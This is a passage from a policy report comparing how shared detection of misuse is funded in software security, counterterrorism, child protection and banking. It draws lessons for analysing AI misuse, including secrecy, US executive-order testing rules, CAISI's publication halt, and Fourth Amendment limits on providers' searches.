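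The OpenAI Foundation is a new source of money that could be larger than all of these. OpenAI expects it to invest at least $1 billion within a year in medicine, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* includes defences against biological misuse and hacking in that term. If 1% of the money went to misuse analysis, it would be worth four Vanderbilt grants. A researcher who took the money might hesitate to publish a finding that ChatGPT's monitoring was poor, but OpenAI could also offer records that no government or independent foundation has.

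## How shared detection is paid for in other fields

People in software security, counterterrorism, child protection and banking had to decide who pays for detection before AI companies did. In each field, private firms see much of the suspicious material, and much of the benefit of acting on it goes to people outside them.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the shared catalogue of software flaws. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry non-profit, runs a database of terrorist content. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Banks report suspicious payments to a government unit.

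| Field | Who detects | Who analyses | Who pays | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Software companies and researchers | NIST, for the most important flaws | The US government for the catalogue, participants for their own work | Anyone |
| Terrorist content | Online platforms | Each platform, with a small central staff | Mostly technology companies | GIFCT members |
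| Child sexual abuse material | Online services | NCMEC, then police | Services for detection, largely taxpayers for the rest | Police; services can match known files |
| Suspicious payments | Banks and other regulated firms | A government unit, then police | Firms for detection, mostly taxpayers for analysis | Government agencies |

### The CVE catalogue and its only sponsor

Since 1999 the CVE programme has given publicly known software flaws standard identifiers, so a hospital, its software supplier and a security firm can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that more than 530 organisations, including software companies, research groups and national agencies, can assign identifiers. These organisations use their own staff to do this work.

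The US government pays for the central part of the system through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its only federal sponsor. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it under contract. Anyone can consult the catalogue for free, so it is about as close to a pure public good as security information can be.

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract for the CVE programme was about to expire. Without a renewal, the programme would have stopped listing new security flaws and its website would eventually have closed. CISA extended the contract by 11 months the evening before it ran out. The contract is worth $57.8 million according to federal documents cited in The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*, but that appears to be the total, not a yearly cost.

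Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, wrote in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that the problem was contract administration and that there was "no funding issue". But a MITRE vice president told The Record that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that somebody did have to find money. Either way, a delay at one American agency nearly stopped a service that defenders use worldwide.

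The funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and that CVE appears to have become a protected item in CISA's budget. Previously, according to board member Pete Allor, it competed with other projects for leftover money. The price is still secret. The CVE Board's minutes (2026) record that the secretariat refused when a board member asked again in January 2026 to see the contract.

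Protection within CISA's budget also depends on the size of that budget. A spending bill before Congress in January 2026 would have given the agency $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than its budget at the time, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Two members of Congress tried to put the programme into law through that summer's defence bill, but the House never voted on their amendment.

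Before CISA announced the extension, several board members launched a CVE Foundation. They wanted to move the programme to a non-profit with "multiple funding sources", as The Record reported, but the foundation began to reconsider once the contract was secure. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs its own vulnerability database, which still relies on CVE identifiers. Europe has about a fifth of the organisations that assign those identifiers, but CISA remains the programme's only federal sponsor. This resembles the result in Varian's model of total effort, in which the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. The arrangement is simple to run, but it leaves the other users exposed if that party withdraws its support.

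### More software flaws than NIST can analyse

The standards agency NIST runs a National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to each flaw's identifier, such as how severe the flaw is and which products it affects. A hospital needs these details, not just the identifier, to decide whether to repair a flaw tonight or next year.

A large backlog of unanalysed flaws began to grow in early 2024. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog because submissions had risen by 263% since 2020 (NIST, 2026). In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises those that pose the greatest general risk, including those that attackers are known to be exploiting. It lists the rest as "lowest priority" and has moved most of the backlog into a "not scheduled" category.

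The pressure has grown since, partly because AI makes flaws easier to find. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the programme had published more than 67,000 flaws by mid-September. At that pace the total for 2026 would be about 94,000, more than twice as many as NIST analysed in its best year.

Giving priority to the worst flaws was probably right, and users can still ask NIST to look at a particular one. But NIST also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that submitted a flaw had already supplied one. That avoids duplicate work, but it removes an independent check when a company rates a flaw in its own product. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Without one, a company's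 security tools cannot easily match the flaw to the programs the company has installed.

CISA has announced a pilot in which selected AI companies will assign identifiers to flaws they discover with their own models. This should speed up cataloguing, but someone will still have to work out which flaws matter.

### A terrorist content database that belongs to its members

GIFCT's database holds hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from files. When a member platform finds a terrorist recruitment video, it can add the video's hash. Other members can then check whether anybody has uploaded the same video to their services, and each decides what to do about a match. A hash carries no information about users and is extremely difficult to turn back into the original video, so companies can warn each other without sharing users' files.

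At the end of 2024, GIFCT's hash-sharing database contained about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items (GIFCT, 2025). Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use it, which makes it a club good.

Such a club is cheap to run. GIFCT spent $3.3 million in 2024, including $183,753 on the database and incident response combined. The true cost is higher, since some staff time probably appears under other headings and the members pay their own engineers and moderators. Still, a small central budget can support a lot of detection if the participants do most of the work.

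GIFCT's income was $3.2 million in member contributions, about $98,000 less than it spent. It suggests how much each company should contribute based on the company's revenue. The top tier starts at $750,000, so no more than four companies can have given that much, and losing one of them would leave a large shortfall.

The weak point is checking whether hashes are correct. Members can record whether they agree with another member's hash, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Most of it was agreement, though the hashes members chose to review may not be representative. A company that checks a rival's hash does the work while every member benefits, so public-goods theory would predict the low figure. Mistakes matter because about three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour concern the glorification of terrorism, which is often a matter of judgement.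 Checking also gets harder over time, because privacy laws require companies to delete old files and the company that submitted a hash may no longer have the original.

Members must publish rules against terrorism, issue regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights. A file-sharing site with three employees may struggle to meet these conditions, and terrorists may prefer sites of this kind.

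Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that began with support from the United Nations, concentrates on such platforms. Both governments and technology companies fund it. Canada paid to develop the non-profit's Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, which alerts companies to terrorist material on their services whether or not they belong to GIFCT. Public money therefore helps protect organisations outside GIFCT, where the earlier example of five organisations suggested it would do most good.

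Having several funders does not make an organisation's position secure. Tech Against Terrorism used to help platforms qualify for GIFCT membership, but GIFCT took over that work in 2025. If GIFCT had been paying for the help, Tech Against Terrorism will have had to replace the income.

GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports a record seven new members, including Anthropic. GIFCT activated its emergency procedure 14 times that year, twice as often as in 2024. It revised the procedure during 2025, so the increase may not mean that attacks became twice as common.

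### Child abuse material and the limits of police capacity

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but does not require them to look for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC adds what information it can and passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. Federal grants cover much of NCMEC's budget, and donors, including technology companies, provide most of the rest.

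NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the apparent fall came about because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine many reports about one viral image. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. NCMEC attributed part of the remaining fall to end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from seeing what users send. Meta had made it standard on Messenger.

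The count of AI-related reports, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, is even easier to misread. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had submitted the vast majority of the 2025 reports after searching material it had collected from outside sources to train its AI models. Amazon was mostly finding known images in that material, not catching people using AI to make new ones. NCMEC said it could do nothing with these reports because Amazon had not told it where the files came from. Amazon said it had set its detection threshold low to avoid missing anything.

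A narrower figure comes from Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, through which technology companies warn each other about child abuse. The group's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* reports that members shared 5,000 AI-related signals that year, 17 times as many as in 2024. This figure too depends partly on how much companies look and share. The Tech Coalition is also developing a standard form for reporting AI-generated material to NCMEC, which might have made Amazon's reports more useful.

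In April 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of what happens after a company files a report. Its researchers interviewed 66 people in police forces, technology companies, NCMEC and other non-profits. Police officers said they received far more reports than they could investigate and often could not tell which were urgent. A report about someone forwarding an old image in outrage could look much like one about a person who was abusing a child.

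Part of the problem was that some companies left important fields on the form blank, such as whether an image was a widely shared meme. If a company did not state that an employee had looked at a file, NCMEC and the police often could not open it without a warrant, partly because a federal appeals court has treated NCMEC as part of the government. NCMEC had also been slow to improve its software and had trouble keeping engineers, who could earn more at technology companies.

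The study cited estimates that between 5% and 8% of reports led to an arrest in the United States. The other reports may still have been useful, since several can concern one suspect and some help to identify a child or remove an image. But the estimate suggests that better information in existing reports would help children more than another million poor reports.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, receives few enough reports that its staff can assess them. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed 311,610 (69%). NCMEC could not simply copy its methods, because the charity's main task is to get images taken down, which requires less evidence than finding the person who uploaded them.

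### Banks pay billions to report suspicious payments

Banks are the closest comparison to AI providers. A payment, like a request to a chatbot, usually looks suspicious only in context, and both kinds of firm hold their customers' private records.

American banks must file a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when a transaction looks like money laundering, fraud or another crime. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Britain's equivalent, a unit within the National Crime Agency, received 872,048 in 2023/24.

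The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. In 2017, these banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent $2.4 billion to comply with the rules. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 11 banks of different sizes and found that they spent between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses on compliance in 2018. Smaller banks tended to spend a larger share.

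FinCEN's budget was about $190 million in 2023, so those 19 banks had spent more than 12 times as much on detecting and reporting as the government spent on the whole agency that receives the reports. FinCEN has about 300 staff. Even if they did nothing else, each would have to read about 60 reports every working day to get through them all.

FinCEN puts the reports in a database that investigators can search, so it is hard to tell how many are useful. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. Banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful, and the figure leaves out reports that investigators read without contacting the bank. The GAO came closer to measuring that kind of use when it surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72% of them had used bank reports in investigations between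 2015 and 2018. But that figure counts people rather than reports, so investigators may never have opened most of the reports.

Europe's record is not much better. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports, a share unchanged since 2006.

Britain has tried to correct the imbalance with a levy on larger firms covered by the money-laundering rules. The levy has been in place since 2022 and is designed to raise about £100 million a year. Some of the money pays for better handling of the reports and more staff to analyse them. The firms therefore pay for part of the analysis as well as the detection, and the income does not depend on one sponsor's goodwill.

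### Why more reports can mean less information

A bank risks a heavy penalty if it misses a crime but very little if it reports an innocent customer. In Britain, a bank employee who fails to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. In the United States, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after failing to monitor most of its transactions. Some American online services face similar incentives, because they can be fined up to $1 million if they knowingly fail to report child abuse material more than once.

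In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models a system in which banks report suspicious payments and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. In the model, larger fines for failing to report make banks report more, but beyond some point the extra, weaker reports make the strong ones hard to identify.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a bank has 10,000 unusual payments:

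- 100 have a 20% chance of being criminal, which makes 20 crimes.
- 900 have a 2% chance, which makes 18 crimes.
- 9,000 have a 0.1% chance, which makes 9 crimes.

Filing a report costs the bank 50. If the fine for missing a crime is 5,000, the bank will report any payment with more than a 1% chance of being criminal, since the expected fine is then greater than the cost of reporting. It reports 1,000 payments, of which 38 are criminal. If the fine is 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.05% and the bank reports all 10,000 payments, of which 47 are criminal.

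The larger fine produces ten times as many reports. If the government can read only 500 reports, and they all look alike, it will find two or three crimes with the larger fine, compared with about 19 with the smaller one.

If the bank marked each report with its honest estimate of the risk, the government could read the 100 strongest first and then 400 from the second group. It would find about 28 crimes under either fine. But a bank that expects to be blamed for marking a criminal payment "low risk" will mark everything "high risk". Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so they have a reason to leave out the weakest.

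Reporting systems can also become overloaded when there is no penalty for failing to report. Researchers aren't fined for not submitting software flaws, yet NIST's backlog grew because flaws had become easier to find and could not be analysed quickly enough to keep up.

### What carries over to AI misuse

Hash matching works only if somebody has already found the file. That suits terrorist videos and abuse images, which people copy and share for years, but AI can produce a new image every time, and no existing hash will match it. Child-protection teams have responded by adding classifiers that try to recognise abuse in unfamiliar material. The number of Tech Coalition members using them for images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching, and people have to review their results.

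Text is even harder to match. The "Date Bait" gang could have asked ChatGPT to rewrite its love letters for each victim, and a hash of one letter would not have matched the next. AI providers could instead match details that criminals reuse because replacing them takes effort, such as bank accounts, phone numbers and the addresses of fake websites. Banks and messaging platforms could use these details too.

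A match also proves less in most AI cases. Possessing an abuse image is a crime almost regardless of the reason, whereas a fraud victim and a scammer may paste the same message into a chatbot. Most reports of AI misuse would therefore be more like a bank's reports of suspicious activity than a hash match, and AI providers often know less than banks about who their customers are. If lawmakers required AI firms to report misuse and penalised only failures to report, the firms would probably submit many weak reports.

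Even one provider could overwhelm a public analysis unit. If Anthropic reported all 1.45 million accounts it banned in half a year, and an analyst needed ten minutes for each, reading the reports would take about 240,000 hours, or six months' work for roughly 270 people. The expansion NIST has requested for CAISI would create 34 posts in total.

Common identifiers like those of the CVE programme would also be useful. AI companies give the same criminal group different names, so a shared register of groups and methods would reduce double counting. It could be cheap to run if, as with CVE, participants made most of the entries themselves. It would be less reliable than a catalogue of software flaws, because anyone with the right software can check whether a flaw exists, while linking accounts to a criminal group takes private records and much inference. A public entry might also warn the group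 that investigators had noticed it, so access to some of the register would have to be restricted.

The funder of such a register would need to pay for analysts and independent checks from the start, since these were the first things to fall behind at NIST and GIFCT. The register would also need a reserve or a second funder. CVE's users depended on one American contract and GIFCT depends on a few large companies, while funding for banks' detection is spread much more widely because the law makes every bank pay for its own. A register funded mainly by OpenAI and Anthropic would also have a conflict of interest, because its analysts would be reporting on the companies that paid their salaries.

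## How the case for public investment differs from intelligence-led security

Taxpayers might pay for a shared register of gangs and their methods either to help banks protect their customers or to help detectives make arrests. The economic case for public investment is that analysis of misuse benefits many people, so firms supply too little of it. Under intelligence-led security, officials collect information about threats, decide which are most serious, and direct police or security resources at chosen people and groups.

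### Intelligence-led policing, from Kent to a national model

Kent Constabulary, a police force in south-east England, developed the approach in the early 1990s, when burglary and car theft were rising and money was short. The force ranked calls from the public by seriousness and referred some minor ones to other agencies. This freed officers for new intelligence units, which looked for the fairly small number of people who committed a large share of the crimes. Detectives could then concentrate on those people instead of treating each burglary as a separate case.

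A later guide from the US Department of Justice credited Kent's approach with a 24% drop in crime over three years. Recorded crime was also falling across England in the mid-1990s, so other causes probably contributed. Analysts abroad took an interest. *Intelligence Led Policing*, a collection from an international association of police analysts (IALEIA), includes a chapter by Kent's principal analyst.

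The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, a former London police officer, gave the idea its best-known definition. *Intelligence-led policing*, his 2003 paper for the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes three stages: analysts interpret what criminals are doing, they persuade decision-makers to take notice, and the decision-makers find ways to reduce crime. Even an accurate analysis won't reduce crime if the commander who receives it ignores it or doesn't know how to respond.

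Ratcliffe (2008), in *Intelligence-Led Policing*, calls the approach a business model and a managerial philosophy. It helps a police force use the officers and money it already has. It does not show how large the force's budget should be, or whether the state should pay for work that a private firm could do. Samuelson's condition addresses both questions.

Britain turned the approach into a national system, the National Intelligence Model, whose statutory code of practice took effect in January 2005, according to Knowledge Hub's *Intelligence Management APP*. *Guidance on the National Intelligence Model* (2005), written for the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO), set out how forces should follow it. Police leaders still work in much this way. The College of Policing's *Tasking and coordination* (2026) describes strategic and tactical meetings where they direct resources according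 to intelligence priorities. For example, they might make fraud against pensioners a priority at a strategic meeting, then assign detectives to a particular gang at a tactical one.

In intelligence-led policing, analysts write "target profiles" of people and groups, and "problem profiles" of recurring patterns, such as thefts around a railway station. Ratcliffe (2016), in the second edition of *Intelligence-led policing*, widened the definition to include police work beyond organised crime and repeat offenders. A police analyst could therefore produce much the same study of a fraud method as a publicly funded researcher. They would differ mainly in why they chose the subject and who could read the result.

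### Six points of comparison

The table describes each approach in its purest form.

| | Public investment | Intelligence-led security |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for spending | Firms supply too little of the work | The threat ranks high enough |
| Object | Patterns and methods of misuse | Named or suspected people and groups |
| Customer | Everyone at risk | An agency that can act |
| Default | Publish, unless release would do harm | Keep secret, unless release would help |
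| Legal powers | Usually none, so access depends on consent | Warrants, surveillance and arrest |
| Measure of success | Harm avoided by everyone who uses the findings | Arrests made and groups disrupted |

The economic case for public funding and the security case can favour different kinds of misuse. American AI companies lose money when Chinese companies copy their models, and they already work together to detect it. The economic case for a subsidy is therefore weak, even though the copying may be a serious threat and a security agency might make it a top priority. The economic case is stronger for romance scams, which providers have little reason of their own to investigate, although they would seldom be a national priority.

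What analysts put in a report depends on who it is for. A police force may want a suspect's address and phone number, which would be useless to most banks and unlawful to publish. A bank wants to know what a fraudulent payment looks like, whoever sends it. An agency could easily pay for excellent reports that contain nothing a bank can use.

Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep information secret by default, because publication cannot be undone. An analyst who is unsure whether a report would help criminals can wait a week and still publish it. The danger is that nobody has to justify extending the delay, even by years, and the people who would have used the report do not know to ask for it.

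Legal powers are the greatest advantage of the intelligence-led approach. A university team that suspects a gang is using several chatbots can only ask the providers for help. Police can seek a court order for the gang's records and trace its money through banks, although records held abroad may take months to obtain.

Success is harder to measure under the public-investment approach because arrests are easier to count than frauds prevented by published warnings. An agency under pressure to show results might therefore prefer arrests even when warnings would prevent more harm.

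### A new rental fraud under both approaches

An invented example shows how the choice affects victims. Forty gangs begin using AI to impersonate letting agents. Their software finds people looking for flats, holds convincing conversations with them and asks for a deposit. Together the gangs take £2 million a month.

An intelligence-led police unit has enough detectives to pursue two of 40 gangs. It picks the two largest, which each take £300,000 a month, and says nothing in public while it collects evidence. After six months it arrests both gangs, and losses fall by £600,000 a month. This saves £3.6 million over the first year, but the other 38 gangs keep operating.

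A publicly funded team studies the method instead. After one month it publishes the signs shared by all forty gangs, such as refusing to allow viewings and asking for payment into a newly opened account. Banks, property websites and AI providers adjust their checks, and losses fall by a quarter, or £500,000 a month. Over the remaining 11 months this saves £5.5 million, including money that would have gone to gangs nobody had identified.

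The two approaches can interfere with each other. If the report alerts the two largest gangs and they escape arrest, the total saving stays at £5.5 million. If the team publishes only after the arrests, the year's saving is only slightly more, at £5.7 million. But if it can publish the common signs after a month without alerting those two gangs, the police still make their arrests and the saving rises to £8.2 million.

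All these figures assume that the remaining gangs neither adapt to the checks nor take over the arrested gangs' business. In practice they would do both, so each saving would shrink over time. The example still shows why police and analysts should discuss what to leave out of a report before they argue over whether to publish it.

### The argument for joining the two

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make the strongest argument for using intelligence in publicly funded analysis. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, they argue that governments need their own assessment of what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced AI.

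AI companies mostly test the models they plan to sell. A hostile state might train a different model, using military or criminal data that no company has. To find out what such a model could do, somebody would have to deliberately build a model with dangerous abilities and study it under strict security. Zelikow and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to do this work because it is unlikely to be profitable, and that they may lack the classified information needed to do it properly.

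The argument combines the case for public investment with the case for intelligence-led security. Unprofitable work that protects a whole country is a standard example of a public good, which is a reason for taxpayers to fund it. The work also needs classified information, which is a reason to involve intelligence agencies. It can help those agencies too, because researchers who build a dangerous model learn the signs of such a project and can tell intelligence officers what to look for.

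Something similar applies to ordinary misuse of a company's model. A provider might see an unknown customer asking for help with unremarkable code, while an intelligence agency knows that the customer works for a foreign military unit but not that the unit uses AI. Neither could write a good threat analysis without the other's information.

The argument is much weaker for fraud. Zelikow and colleagues are concerned with strategic surprise, such as new biological weapons or hacking tools. The best evidence about a romance scam is in the records of AI companies, banks and messaging platforms. An intelligence agency might hold useful information about a large fraud gang, but most of its secrets would add nothing to those records.

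The argument does not require a secret organisation either. Zelikow and colleagues note that Britain and the United States had put civilian institutes in charge, with links to the security services, and are reluctant to second-guess that choice. They also want the institutes to publish guidance and explain their judgements in terms that worried citizens can understand. In their view, evaluators should identify risks, and democratic governments should weigh those risks against the benefits. Voters and legislators can hardly do this without knowing what the evaluators found.

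### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can destroy most of the value of a public good. In the earlier example of five organisations, the efficient amount of analysis was 8.4 units, which cost 67 and was worth about 244 to the five together.

If only the police can read the same 8.4 units of analysis, those units are worth about 49, which is less than they cost. The efficient amount falls to 2 units, the same as a provider would buy for itself. Secret analysis can be worth more than this if criminals would exploit a published version, or if secrecy lets police make an arrest that publicity would have prevented. But if an official justifies a budget by the benefit to everyone and then restricts the results to one agency, the spending delivers only a fifth of that benefit.

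### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the leading role in assessing AI models' hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires a classified process for measuring those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

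The order lists the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only as one of the bodies to be consulted, and does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Other parts of the order combine the two approaches. Prosecutors must prioritise people who use AI to hack computers, which is close to intelligence-led security. A new clearinghouse must find software flaws and help distribute repairs, which would benefit anyone who uses the software. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. It also warns that government systems holding sensitive details about models and threats could become targets.

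The case for classifying the tests is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to improve their own systems. Developers could also train a model to do well on questions they had seen. But the article also says a wholly confidential process makes it hard for customers, researchers and smaller developers to judge whether officials apply the rules consistently.

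The administration kept the rules secret as well as the tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities but does not clearly define that phrase, and that it excludes open-weight models. Companies that the White House had not invited to its meetings did not know what the framework contained. Economists would call the framework a club good, since only some companies had access to it, and the list of those companies was not published. Knowing that open-weight models are exempt would help a criminal very little, since anyone can already download them.

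The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that officials are choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. That goes further than the order itself, which says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the government had separately made Anthropic suspend access to a model that June, so a company might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

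The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to release the key documents at the end of October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework, and said no part of any record could be released.

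### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said CAISI was still testing models internally.

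The halt was partial. In July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later that month it published its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, and the US government has a political reason to publicise their weaknesses. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It was now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

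Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers and let businesses know which models are unsafe. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models reportedly left out findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to study them. Propaganda and censorship are a kind of misuse, since a government can use a model to manipulate what people read.

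The public's loss is hard to measure because CAISI had published little about American models before June. The clearest loss is information about how quickly dangerous abilities spread. A bank that knows open-weight models are about to match a certain hacking skill can repair its systems first. If only the NSA knows, the bank has to rely on the NSA to tell it.

An official said the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press found that some people expected the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps a budget above its $10 million a year. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Regular publication by a civilian centre would at least make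 such interference easier to notice.

### AISI and Britain's security services

Britain's AISI shows that a public body can have close ties to intelligence agencies and still publish its findings. AISI is civilian, but its interim director came from GCHQ, and Transformer reports that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. AISI still published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. It has since published tests of open-weight models' hacking skills, citing results from internal testing in 2025 as well.

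Delayed publication is a useful compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. A result that might help attackers while a model is new can become harmless once everyone knows what the model can do, and an institute can release it then. AISI still restricts some of its research, and outsiders cannot tell what share of its important findings it withholds.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also uses secret information to warn organisations. Its free Early Warning service, which draws partly on non-public sources, tells them about signs of an attack on their networks. The recipient learns that a particular computer may be infected, but not how the centre knows. In April 2026 the UK government asked businesses to join the service as part of a voluntary security pledge. A similar service could tell an AI provider that a particular account deserves attention. However, warning a provider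 about a customer raises a legal problem that doesn't arise with infected computers.

### Innocent people among the suspects

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and crimes they have only imagined. Any system for detecting misuse has to search some of these conversations, and because misuse is rare, even an accurate system will flag many innocent people.

For example, a provider might have 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are criminals. A very good detector that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 criminals and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in ten of the people flagged would be criminals.

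If the provider's staff review the flags, an innocent user may lose some privacy and perhaps an account. The harm could be much worse if the provider sends every flag to the police or an intelligence agency. A novelist who asked about poisons might be questioned at an airport years later without knowing why. Secret files are also hard to correct, because the people in them do not know what to challenge.

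Choosing targets from past intelligence can add its own bias. If analysts have mostly studied Chinese-speaking scam gangs, they will have more examples of how these gangs write, and may flag more innocent Chinese speakers. The extra flags can then look like evidence that the original focus was right.

The June order gives the US government access to models, not to users' conversations. But Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that this access still has privacy implications, because companies train the models on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people.

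### When a company's search becomes a state search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and the police usually need a warrant to read private messages. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. If the company finds evidence of a crime, it can generally give it to the police, who can examine what the company has already examined.

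The company loses this freedom if it acts as the government's agent. Courts look mainly at how far officials encouraged or controlled the search, and whether the company had its own reasons to search. If a court decides that the search was the government's and lacked a necessary warrant, prosecutors may be unable to use the evidence.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied these ideas to online child abuse material. AOL used hashes to check email attachments, and one of four images in a message from Walter Ackerman matched a known file. AOL sent the message and all four images to NCMEC, where an analyst opened them without a warrant.

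A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or, failing that, a government agent. The court relied mainly on the special duties and powers Congress had given NCMEC, rather than on the federal grants that cover much of its budget. NCMEC had also carried out its own search, because it went further than AOL's automated check by opening the email and the other three images. Ackerman's conviction survived because the same court ruled in 2020 that the investigators had acted in good faith under the law as they understood it.

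Later courts have disagreed about whether the police need a warrant to open files flagged by a hash match. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), one appeals court let a detective open files without a warrant after Google had matched them to known abuse images, because the match made their contents virtually certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another court required a warrant because no Google employee had looked at the defendant's files. A third court took a similar view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

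A flag on a chatbot conversation is far less certain than a hash match, so even the reasoning in *Miller* would give police little support for reading the conversation without a warrant. The legal risk is lower if the provider's staff have read the conversation first, but this makes each report more expensive.

*United States v. Rosenow* (2022) involved work closer to that of AI companies' investigators. After a tip from a money-transfer company, Yahoo's staff linked accounts that were selling the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines and passed evidence to NCMEC and the authorities. The appeals court held that Yahoo was not a government agent, because it had its own reasons for keeping such users off its service and its legal duty to report known abuse did not make it one. An AI provider that investigates a gang and then tells the police would probably be in a similar position.

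### How public money could change the answer

Public funding alone is unlikely to make a company's actions count as the state's. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a private school's decisions to dismiss staff were not state action, even though at least 90% of its budget came from public funds. The case was not about searches, but it suggests that a general grant to a provider's investigation team would not by itself make the team's searches state action.

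Paying for results is more dangerous. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a suspicious case and found drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration had paid him for earlier tips, and he expected that it might pay him again. An appeals court treated him as a government agent because officials had encouraged this kind of search and he had no other legitimate reason to open the case. If a government paid AI companies for each criminal they reported, courts could treat the companies as government agents too.

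Officials can also go too far without paying for a search or ordering one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railways to test certain employees for drugs and alcohol but did not require it. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed legal barriers to the tests, made plain that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. A "voluntary" programme for detecting AI misuse could likewise come under the Fourth Amendment if officials chose what providers looked for and received everything they found.

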